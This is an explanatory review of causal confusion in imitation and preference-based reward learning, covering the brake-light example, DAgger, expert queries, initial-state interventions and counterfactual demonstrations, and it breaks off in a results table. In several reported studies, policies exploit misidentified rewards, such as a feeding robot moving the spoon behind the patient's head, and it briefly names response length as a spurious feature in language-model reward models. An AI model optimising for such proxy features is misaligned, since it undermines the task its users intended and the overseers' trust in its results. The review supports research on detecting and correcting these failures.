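# Expert questions and altered demonstrations for separating causal from spurious features in imitation and reward learning

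## Why demonstrations and preferences can leave the cause undecided

Imitation learning and reward learning are machine-learning methods that teach a system a task from human examples or judgements instead of hand-written rules. Engineers use both for robots and vehicles, and reward learning for language models too. The system must work out which aspects of a situation the person was responding to from a limited set of examples, which often fit several answers. One remedy is to ask the person, and another is to train on examples in which someone has deliberately changed the aspects that should not matter.

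The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task while the system records each state, such as a camera image, and the expert's action in it. Training then fits a policy π, a function from states to actions, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a low average does not guarantee success in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet.

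Reward learning goes by a longer route. It first infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, and a second algorithm then searches by trial and error for a policy that scores highly (this is reinforcement learning). The usual raw material is comparisons: a person sees two episodes, A and B, and picks one. Most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model of that choice,

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

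where r is the total reward of an episode. Training looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### The brake light

A feature is one measurable aspect of a situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how features mislead a learner, a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the data well. On the road, B drives properly, but A brakes only when the indicator is already on, so a pedestrian in the road does not make it brake.

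The pedestrian is a causal feature, one that the expert's action (or, in reward learning, the person's preference) depends on. The indicator is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the action in the training data but does not influence it. Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on a spurious feature in place of a causal one. This does no harm while new situations resemble the old ones, because the indicator still predicts braking. It becomes harmful under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those seen in training. Behavioural cloning produces such a shift by itself, because the expert's braking turned the indicator on in training, whereas only the policy's own braking can turn it on in use.

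Suppose the pedestrian and the light are either both present or both absent in every recorded state. The rules "brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the light" then prescribe the same action throughout the data, so the ratio of their likelihoods is 1 whether there are ten recorded states or ten million. More data reduces errors due to chance, but the ambiguity here arises because the two features always occur together. In a state with a pedestrian and no light, the rules disagree, and the expert's decision to brake eliminates the second rule.

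That single state is enough only if the expert answers reliably and there are only two candidate rules. With n features, each of which may or may not matter, there are 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. Real recordings also differ from the toy case because the light comes on a moment after the pedestrian appears. The few frames in between do distinguish the rules, but getting only those frames wrong adds very little to a policy's average error.

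A standard statistical test for causes in passively collected data can fail to identify what causes an expert's actions. The test checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a small control benchmark, after adding the expert's previous action to the state as a spurious feature. Before accounting for the previous state and action, the two causal features carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the spurious one carried 0.654. Afterward, the figures were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would suggest that none of the features causes the action. The values are so low because the simulated physics is deterministic, so the present state adds almost no information once the previous state and action are known.

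### Better prediction, worse driving

The best-known evidence from a realistic setting is now a piece of history. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. The policies received a camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the overhead view also contained the car's own past trajectory. De Haan and colleagues reproduced two rows of the results:

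| Policy input | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past trajectory | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past trajectory | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

An intervention means that the game's driver took over because the car had got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds. The quantity labeled "perplexity" is actually a cross-entropy, since a true perplexity cannot fall below 1. The policy with the extra input predicted the expert better but drove worse. The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, but the pattern was the same in a second pair of policies, whose overhead view always had north at the top. In that pair, the policy with the extra input had a lower cross-entropy (0.853 against 0.969) but also a lower distance (96.70 against 235.85).

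De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, whereas Wang and colleagues had attributed it to overfitting to the expert's data distribution. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody changed the trajectory while holding the rest of the scene fixed.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, ran that kind of test on a simulated drone. The policy, a clone of an expert pilot program, had a median error of 0.02 m/s on held-out expert frames but failed all 60 of its missions. Lee then swapped single inputs between frames. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. So the policy was repeating its last command and barely using the image or the goal. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on the measured velocity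 instead, so simply deleting a suspicious feature may not fix the problem. Training on an automated supervisor's labels for states the policy had reached raised success to 21.1% at best, and the policy still copied its last command on expert frames. This is one author's simulation with one training run per recipe, but the swaps leave little doubt that the policy was copying.

Other robots have the same problem as the drone. According to *BPP* (2026), a paper on robot imitation with long observation histories, adding history still often hurts performance, and most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation.

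### The same failure in learned rewards

Comparisons have the same problem, even though a person who judges whole episodes is at least judging outcomes. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took simulated tasks with a known true reward, used that reward to label pairs of episodes, trained a reward model on the labels, and then optimised a policy against the model. No human judged the episodes, so human error cannot explain the results.

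| Task | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 0.966 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding (bring food to a patient's mouth) | 0.976 | 0.057 | 0.437 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun because high speed had correlated slightly with high reward in the data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Nearly all the recorded approaches came from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth had fit the data as well as the distance between them. In each task, the learned reward was higher for this behaviour than for the behaviour of the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation alone can't explain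 the result.

Performance on the feeding task improved with more data, presumably because some of the random actions in the episodes broke the correlation. Performance on the other two tasks barely changed.

Tien and colleagues varied five factors in reward learning. Removing irrelevant features from the input improved performance on Reacher almost linearly. It did not help on Feeding, where the shortcut used a causal feature in the wrong form, a case that does not quite fit the division into causal and spurious features. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Noisy preferences made the policies worse even though test accuracy stayed high, and some models with 0.995 validation accuracy did worse than models with 0.985. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success at feeding from 0.973 to 0.040. In itch scratching, where the reward depends on a combination of contact,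 movement and force, performance rose sharply only after the researchers supplied a ready-made "scratched" feature.

HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends essentially on forward speed, was an exception. Its learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. The risk of causal confusion therefore depends on the task, and simple rewards may avoid it. In a preliminary experiment with fresh feedback, over 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons involving episodes from the latest policy, but success stayed poor, so new data do not automatically contain the contrast needed to separate causal from spurious features.

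In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with planted correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. Recorded episodes that go straight to the goal end there, so calm water predicts success, and a confused reward model rewards the agent for standing still anywhere. Their method selects the next episode by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, and sorts all selected episodes into one ranking. In a world with lava, its mean return was 17.65, against 8.70 for ordinary comparisons. Chen and colleagues concede that the statistical support is weak, with five runs per task. Choosing individual pairs by information gain, without the ranking, often did no better than the baseline.

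*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the failure more cleanly. A simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always has the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model trained on images of the pulling task fell from 1.000 to 0.053. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the model was relying on colour and favouring the wrong cube about 19 times in 20. In a version without images, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task only marginally improved models trained on comparisons alone.

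For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and stylistic bias as examples of suspect features (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the same diagnosis that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

### Observing a feature and setting it

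The recordings lack interventions, which causal inference defines using a causal model. The model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise, and its graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(X), sets X to a chosen value so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into X and leaves the others in place.

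The observational probability p(A | X = x) is the frequency of action A among moments when X happened to equal x. The interventional probability p(A | do(X = x)) is the frequency of A if someone forced X to equal x. The two differ in the car example. Suppose a pedestrian is in the way 5% of the time and the driver brakes for nothing else. Then p(brake | light on) = 1. But if someone wires the light to a switch and flips it at random, p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.05, the same as with the light forced off. If someone instead places a dummy pedestrian in the way at random, the driver brakes every time the dummy is there.

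The light and the brake go together in the recordings because the driver braked a moment ago, which turned the light on, and the pedestrian who prompted the braking is still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that if the causal graph accounts for every statistical independence in the model, a learner whose predictions match the expert's actions under every intervention on the state must have identified the right causal features. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) frames the target as a question about the expert: how would the action change if we set the current state to a given value?

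Framed this way, the question can be put to a person. A simulator, an edited image or a verbal description may be enough, so nobody has to modify a real car. Five kinds of question recur in the literature. Some yield only behaviour, from which the learner must still infer the cause, so the choice of which state or pair to present matters a great deal. With others, the learner asks about the cause directly, and the results depend on how well people know and report their own reasons.

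- What would you do in this state? This is an expert query. The driver gets a clear road with the brake light on, and the answer "keep going" counts against the light. The 2019 algorithm of de Haan and colleagues puts such queries where its candidate policies disagree most.
- Which of these two behaviours is better? A comparison conveys at most one bit, as Hwang and colleagues note, and it separates two explanations only if they favour different sides of the pair.
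- Does this feature matter for the task? A relevance question can dispose of the brake light in one answer, if someone has thought to name the brake light.
- Why did you choose that one? Here the person supplies the feature ("because the cube is larger"), and the learner has to connect the words to something it can measure.
- Could you show the task again in this situation? A new demonstration, say with the indicator disconnected, gives a whole sequence of actions where the old data had none. It also suits underspecified features, which matter to the person but hardly vary in what they have shown so far.

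## Asking the expert what to do where candidate policies disagree

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is the standard way to use expert queries in imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* because cloned policies drift into states that the expert never visited. First, a policy cloned from the expert's demonstrations controls the system, and the expert says what they would have done in each state it reached. The designer then trains a new policy on the old and new data together, repeats the cycle several times, and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

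Suppose a clone errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, in episodes of T steps. A mistake can happen at any step and spoil every step after it, so the extra loss can reach T²ε. If a policy has the same error rate on the states it visits itself, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 1, the two bounds are 100 and 0.1. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its policy has to fit a wider range of states and its ε may well be larger.

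DAgger can fix the brake-light problem in principle. A policy that brakes only for the light keeps driving towards the pedestrian, the expert labels those frames "brake", and after enough of them the light is no longer the better predictor. But DAgger does not track which feature is in doubt. It collects labels wherever the policy goes, including long stretches of empty road where every plausible rule gives the same action. The labels may still not be enough, as with Lee's drone, which kept copying its last command.

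### One network for 2ⁿ policies

De Haan and colleagues keep the candidate explanations apart and use queries only to choose among them. With n features, a candidate is a vector G of n zeros and ones, where a 1 in position i means that feature i is a cause of the expert's action. Training 2ⁿ separate networks is hopeless for any sizeable n, so a single network f plays the part of all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

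Here X is the state and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, which sets every feature outside the candidate set to zero. The square brackets join the masked state and G end to end. The network needs G as an input because a zero could mean either that the brake light is off or that G has hidden it. Each training step draws one of the 2ⁿ possible values of G uniformly at random and adjusts f to predict the expert's recorded action from the features G leaves visible.

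The queries come after this training:

1. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a random G and lets π_G control the system. It stores the states that come up.
2. It gives every stored state a disagreement score, D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))]. Here π_mix is the average of all the candidate policies, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
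3. The expert gives an action for each of the states with the highest scores.
4. The learner checks how well different candidates predict those answers and turns the result into a probability for each feature.

If the expert behaves like one of the candidates, and each is equally likely beforehand, D(X) equals the information gain from the expert's answer, in bits if the logarithms have base 2.

Step 4 needs a shortcut, since nobody can score 2ⁿ candidates. The algorithm draws some values of G, scores each by its fit to the expert's answers, and fits a straight-line model, score(G) ≈ w·G + b. It then assigns each candidate a probability proportional to exp(w·G / τ), where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the probabilities favour high scores. Under this assumption the features are independent, and feature i is a cause with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For 30 features,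 the learner estimates 31 numbers instead of about a billion. It draws new candidates from the updated probabilities, refits, and finally returns the policy for the most probable G. (The published pseudocode fits w to the loss itself, so the sign has to change for a good prediction to raise a feature's probability.)

The linear model cannot represent interactions between features. If either of two features is enough on its own, the value of including one depends on whether the other is already included, and no pair of fixed weights can capture that. De Haan and colleagues defend the assumption of linearity by arguing that the algorithm returns only the single best G.

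### Which question to ask about the brake light

Suppose two features, pedestrian and light, always agree in the recordings, and the driver brakes in half of the frames. The probabilities of braking below are invented but reasonable. The recordings contain no pedestrian without a light, so the 0.5 for the policy that uses both features represents uncertainty. The policy that uses neither feature always predicts the overall frequency of braking, which is also 0.5.

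| Candidate causes | Pedestrian, no light | Pedestrian, light |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Light only | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (π_mix) | 0.5 | 0.8675 |
| D(X) in bits | 0.46 | 0.25 |

In the state without the light, the divergence of 0.99 from the average of 0.5 is 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.92 bits. By symmetry, it is also 0.92 for the light-only policy. It is 0 for the other two, so D = (0.92 + 0.92 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.46. With the light on, the three policies that use at least one feature each diverge from the average by 0.15 bits, and the policy that uses neither diverges by 0.56, so D ≈ 0.25. Because D is larger without the light, the learner asks the expert what to do when there is a pedestrian but no light.

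Suppose the expert answers "brake". The four candidates assign this answer natural log probabilities of −0.01, −4.61, −0.69 and −0.69. A linear fit to these scores gives the pedestrian a weight of 2.30 and the light a weight of −2.30. At a temperature of 1, the probability that the pedestrian is a cause rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the probability that the light is one falls to 0.09. If the learner had asked about the other state, the answer "brake" would have raised both probabilities equally, to 0.58.

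An exact Bayesian calculation over the four candidates gives 0.75 and 0.25 after the first answer, so the straight-line fit is overconfident, although it leads to the same choice. The values of 0.5 are also optimistic, because a real network may extrapolate confidently, in either direction, to a combination it never saw. Part of the disagreement is then due to chance in training.

### Results with queries and with trial runs

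De Haan and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar (a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The researchers again added the expert's previous action as the spurious feature, and in the Atari games it appeared as a small number on the screen. The experts were programs that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, so no human answered the questions.

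On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the correct causal features after a small number of queries and earned more reward than DAgger did with the same number. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar reward. The method also outperformed a version of the same network that left every feature visible, but it closed only part of the gap to a clone that never saw the spurious feature. On Hopper, it did worse than GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until its episodes resemble the expert's. GAIL used about 1,500 episodes in the simulator.

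The method of de Haan and colleagues has a large advantage over DAgger, but it uses the expert's answers only to select among existing policies and never trains the network on them. DAgger trains on every answer, so its policy also learns what to do in new places. If a policy can't learn from the original demonstrations how to steer on some stretch of road, knowing which features matter won't supply the right steering.

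Their second algorithm replaces the expert with trial runs. It draws a candidate G, runs π_G for a whole episode, records the total reward, refits the weights w to the rewards so far, and draws again. It needs only the total reward at the end of each episode, not a reward for each step. On MountainCar and Hopper, it found the correct features within tens of episodes, and the final reward was higher than with expert queries. However, the method requires someone who can score an episode, and people often use imitation because they have no such score.

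Trial runs considerably improved the policies in all three Atari games, but expert queries were ineffective. For both methods, the researchers first compressed each screen into 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown) with a β-VAE, a network that learns to reconstruct images from a short code and whose training encourages each number in the code to vary independently. After trial runs, the policies for Pong and UpNDown matched a clone that used the same kind of code but had never seen the printed action. De Haan and colleagues believe expert queries failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, though they did not test this explanation. It is plausible in Pong, where the paddle's position hardly matters for most of a rally but one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. An average over queried states may not reflect that difference. The image code alone can't explain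 the failure, since the trial runs used it too.

They checked the results of the trial runs in Pong. When they replaced the parts of the code that the algorithm had classified as irrelevant with random values and redrew the screen, the ball and paddles stayed in place and the printed digit changed. When they instead replaced the same number of randomly chosen parts, the ball and paddles changed as well.

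All of this assumes that each input number stands for one feature. To test what happens when that assumption fails, de Haan and colleagues applied a random rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, so that each number became a blend of position, velocity and previous action. MountainCar subtracts one point per time step, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Separated features | Mixed features |
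|---|---|---|
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |
| 30 trial episodes | −137 | −145 |

No choice of G can remove the previous action from the mixed inputs without also removing part of the position and velocity. The loss was larger with expert queries. These figures are reported without spreads and come from one rotation of a three-number state, so the size of the effect on camera images is unknown.

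### Reaching a state instead of setting a feature

De Haan and colleagues motivate their method with an experiment in which someone sets the brake light by hand and watches what the expert does. Their algorithm's experiment is less clean, because it runs the candidate policies and selects from the resulting states, where many features may differ from the recordings at once.

A single answer rarely settles a feature's role, so the linear fit has to estimate it from several answers. The learner also picks all its states at once, so several of them may be nearly identical and address the same uncertainty.

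A more serious limitation is that disagreement can only select from states that occur in the environment, and some contrasts never occur. The light-only policy reaches "pedestrian, no light" simply by failing to brake when a pedestrian appears. But in the cube example from Hwang and colleagues, the larger cube always had the same colour, and no movement of a robot arm changes a cube's colour. All 2ⁿ policies could therefore run forever without producing the informative pair. The light-only policy also reaches its informative state by driving at a pedestrian, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The trial-run version has the same problem.

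Asking the expert where candidate policies disagree doesn't require a way to set individual features. This matters most for images, where the learned features have no names and changing one by hand may produce a meaningless image. The expert instead judges situations that can really occur and that the learner is liable to reach, as running its own policies has just shown. Setting a brake light by hand would give a clearer answer about its role, but someone would first have to suspect that it mattered.

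### Varying the start of the episode

The start of a demonstration is the one point at which experimenters can usually set features without special equipment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) draw each starting state from a distribution that gives every possible state some chance, such as a uniform one, and let the expert demonstrate from there. The method needs no expert queries or reward.

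For each observed feature, the algorithm searches for a variable of the starting state that is statistically related both to the feature's first value and to one of the expert's first H actions, where H is an assumed limit on how long the expert takes to react. If no such variable exists, the algorithm masks the feature. An expert who responds to a feature is responding to some part of the underlying state, so varying that part should change both the feature and the action. The test would be nearly useless later in an episode, because a shared past relates almost everything to everything else. At the start there is no earlier part of the episode to create such relationships, and randomizing the starting state removes the only other source of them, the process that normally sets up an episode.

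In the car example, each episode would start with a pedestrian at a random distance. The brake light's first reading is unrelated to that distance or anything else in the scene, so the algorithm masks the light.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations the test will almost surely not mask a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert's causes stay the same over time and that the expert ignores anything that does not derive from the underlying state. There is no guarantee that the test will mask every spurious feature. For instance, a pedestrian's shadow and the expert's braking both depend on where the pedestrian stands, so the shadow passes both checks and is not masked.

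Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with planted features. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the previous action. In Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, a red dot showed it. Over five runs per task, the masked policies did much better than ordinary clones and came close to clones whose images had the corner covered by a white patch. A gap remained on Reacher, which they attribute to imperfect separation of features in their image code. They too needed a β-VAE, and they name the need for cleanly separable features as their most significant limitation besides the stated assumptions.

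The approach doesn't query the expert, but it still needs the expert to give demonstrations from starting points that may be odd or awkward. It can produce contrasts that running policies cannot. For example, an experimenter can paint cubes independently of their size before the episode starts. The new demonstrations then break the correlation between color and size by themselves, so the statistical test is less needed.

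### Is it causal confusion or covariate shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that cloned policies rely too much on their own previous actions, but they reject the causal explanation. They attribute the problem to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the learner's inputs, caused by feedback. When the policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input at the next step, and the policy brakes again.

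Spencer and colleagues base their argument on the formal definition of confounding, under which a state X and an action A are unconfounded when p(A | X) = p(A | do(X)). De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but the learner in those benchmarks observes all the variables, so Spencer and colleagues find no true confounder. The earlier brake light calculation is compatible with this because it did not condition on the pedestrian. Given both the pedestrian and the light, the probability of braking is the same whether the driver or a switch turned the light on. Cloning would then find the right rule, given unlimited data in which every state occurs.

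That last condition matters most, and Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems accordingly. If the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, cloning with plenty of data is enough. If it doesn't, some error is unavoidable and the problem is harder. For harder problems where the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will visit, they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). One version runs the learner in a simulator and weights each recorded example by how often the learner visits that state divided by how often the expert did. The few frames between the pedestrian's appearance and the light coming on would get a large weight, since a policy that ignores pedestrians spends a lot of time in such states. ALICE needs no new answers from the expert. If the expert never visits some of the learner's states,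 they consider interactive methods like DAgger necessary.

They also reran the standard benchmarks, with 25 expert episodes per task and, in one condition, the previous action as an extra input:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4514.6 ± 111.4 | 4388.4 ± 494.8 | 4338.1 ± 791.7 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
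| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4185.9 ± 1081.1 | 3352.9 ± 1800.9 | 2919.2 ± 1967.9 |

The extra input did no harm on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had shown the failure. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to stronger optimisation and different model classes. De Haan and colleagues had also reported that in some tasks the extra input only raised the number of demonstrations needed, which is consistent with this. The averages for Walker2d and Ant fell with the extra input, but the spreads are too wide to conclude much, and the comparison omits Hopper. Cloning did so well overall that these benchmarks left ALICE little room to show an improvement, so the case for ALICE here is theoretical.

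The MountainCar result weakens the evidence that adding previous actions to the input reliably ruins a cloned policy. It weakens the case for querying the expert less. In the two-feature example, the expert never meets a pedestrian without a light, so reweighting the recordings cannot help, and Spencer and colleagues would also have the designer query the expert. They grant that the queries of de Haan and colleagues can be much more efficient than DAgger's. The practical disagreement is about cases where the states that distinguish the candidate policies are in the recordings but rare. In those cases, a simulator may be able to replace the expert. Causal confusion can occur in both settings, with or without a confounder in the formal sense.

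### Experts who act on what the learner cannot see

Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal diagnosis holds in one case. A clone can fail even with unlimited data if something the learner never observes influences both the states and the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) separates these hidden confounders into two kinds, which the conference slides illustrate with a drone. The pilot may have changed direction to avoid a no-fly zone, which the pilot knows about and the learner doesn't. A recorded movement may also have been unintentional and due to wind, which neither of them observes.

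In their model the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t,

where s_t is the visible state, u_t is what only the expert knows, and e_t is noise such as wind, with an average of zero. A learner might try to infer u_t from the history of the episode. But an ordinary clone trained on the history also picks up e_t, because the wind has already left traces in recent states and actions. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one moment is independent of the noise k steps earlier. If π_h is the best policy that uses only the history h_t, then

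E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

since a history that ends k steps ago contains no information about the present gust. The old history serves as what statisticians call an instrumental variable, a quantity related to the input but not to the noise. Their algorithm, DML-IL, learns a model that generates the last k steps from the older history, and then fits the policy to generated histories in place of the recorded ones.

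Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated airline that sets ticket prices and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed visible only to the expert. Each learner had 40 episodes of 500 steps. In the ticket task, ordinary cloning, with or without the history, performed close to a random policy, and DML-IL came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew. At k = 20, it was hardly better in the ticket task than a method that ignores the expert's private information, because a history that stops 20 steps ago gives little information about the present season. The user also has to supply k or an upper bound on it, and Shao and colleagues admit that the user generally cannot verify it from the data.

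DML-IL uses no expert queries, but its model shows what they could and could not contribute. An expert who says what they *would* do reports an intended action, which excludes noise such as wind, so queries remove e_t directly. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger can cope with hidden confounders when an expert is available, but they avoid it because many applications have no expert to query. The private information u_t is harder to handle. Their bound on the shortfall from the expert's reward contains a term 2T²δ, where δ measures how much of u_t the history fails to reveal, and this term remains even if the learner fits the expert's answers perfectly.

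Suppose a driver brakes for a child hidden from the camera by a parked van. None of the 2ⁿ sets of visible features is correct, and the disagreement score can only help to choose the least bad of them. If asked whether the brake light matters, the driver truthfully answers "no", and the learner drops the light. It is right to do so, because on the road the light comes on only after the learner has braked. But the light was the only trace of the child in the recordings, so the learner still cannot tell when to brake. It needs another sensor, or a question open enough for the driver to mention the child.

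## Showing the user a counterfactual demonstration after a failure

A simulator or image editor can change a scene in ways that no policy could by acting, such as giving a cube another colour. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses such edits after a trained policy fails in a new setting, to find out what made it fail and whether the user wants the policy to ignore that difference.

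Peng and colleagues use data augmentation, which means making altered copies of training examples so that a model learns to ignore whatever the copies vary. Designers usually decide what to vary, but Peng and colleagues argue that designers can't know this in advance because users want different things. For example, if a robot trained to fetch apples is told to "get the fruit", one household may want only apples, while another would be happy with any fruit.

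### The glass mug in three phases

Peng and colleagues explain the method with an imagined household robot. The factory trained it on ceramic and metal mugs, but its owner has a glass one. The owner says "get my mug", and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner, seeing only the crash, could blame the table or the mug's position just as easily as the glass.

The owner demonstrates once how to fetch the glass mug. To diagnose the failure, the system uses a list of features for the objects in the scene (Peng and colleagues call them visual concepts) and an editor that can change them. It turns the glass mug into a ceramic one, leaves everything else alone, and runs the old policy in the edited scene. If the policy now acts as the owner did, the system has found a change that would have prevented the failure.

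The owner sees the crash next to the counterfactual demonstration, in which the robot fetches a ceramic mug from the same place. The owner then gives feedback by saying whether the mug's material should matter for the task.

**Adaptation.** If the owner says no, the system copies the owner's demonstration once for each material on its list. It edits the images in each copy to show that material, keeps the actions the same, and retrains the policy on these copies. If the owner says yes, it trains the policy on the single demonstration. The cycle starts again if the owner reports another failure.

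The diagnosis phase looks for the smallest edit that works. Let s₀′ be the starting state in which the policy failed, s₀ᶜᶠ an edited version of it, and Φ(s)ᵢⱼ the value of feature j of object i in state s. The system solves

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s₀′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ], subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε for every step t.

The bracket equals 1 when a feature's value has changed and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the edits. The policy takes actions aₜᶜᶠ in the edited scene, and the user takes actions aₜʰ in the real one. Changing the mug's material is one edit, and changing the table's colour as well makes two, so the system chooses the first option if both would correct the policy's behaviour.

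The constraint defines success as matching the user's demonstration, so the system needs neither a reward function nor access to the policy's internals. But a policy that fetches the ceramic mug by a different but equally good route violates the constraint. Peng and colleagues mention measuring the distance between whole trajectories as an alternative to their step-by-step comparison.

### A fact about the machine and a fact about the user

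Finding out why the policy failed does not establish whether the owner wants the material to matter, or vice versa. In a variation on the example, the owner considers the glass object a cup, not a mug. The unfamiliar material may confuse the policy in exactly the same way, but the robot should not treat all materials alike for this owner.

The system can test the policy without a human by intervening on a feature and running the policy. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to real hardware in *Predictive Red Teaming*. They used an image editor to make twelve changes to camera images from the start of an episode, including coloured lighting, new table colours, stray objects and a different table height. They then measured how far each edited image was from the training images in the policy's internal representation, and used the share of images beyond a threshold distance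 as the predicted failure rate.

In more than 500 trials with a robot arm, the predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another. The causes of failure were hard to guess. Changing the table's height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference. For one policy, Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. Their method misses changes that a camera can't see, such as an object's weight, and testers have to choose which factors to test. It also doesn't identify the behaviour a user would want when a factor changes.

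The user's distinctive contribution is to say what they want. Peng and colleagues still have the user check the diagnosis, because several edits may make the policy succeed. The counterfactual also shows the user a feature they might not have thought of.

A policy can also fail because it lacks skill. *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a forerunner of the method, distinguishes policies that have the wrong goal from policies that can't reach the right one. Peng (2023), in *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, draws the same distinction. If the policy succeeds in a counterfactual, as when it fetched the ceramic mug, that is evidence that it has the skill. If it fails under every edit, it may lack the skill, or the list may not include the cause.

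### What people identified

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulations, with policies that act on images.

| Simulation | Task | Features the editor can change |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Move to a coloured goal | Colour (4 values) |
| Minigrid | Pick up a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | Colour (4 values) |
| VIMA | Put one object on another with a robot arm | Shape (29 values), colour (81 values) |

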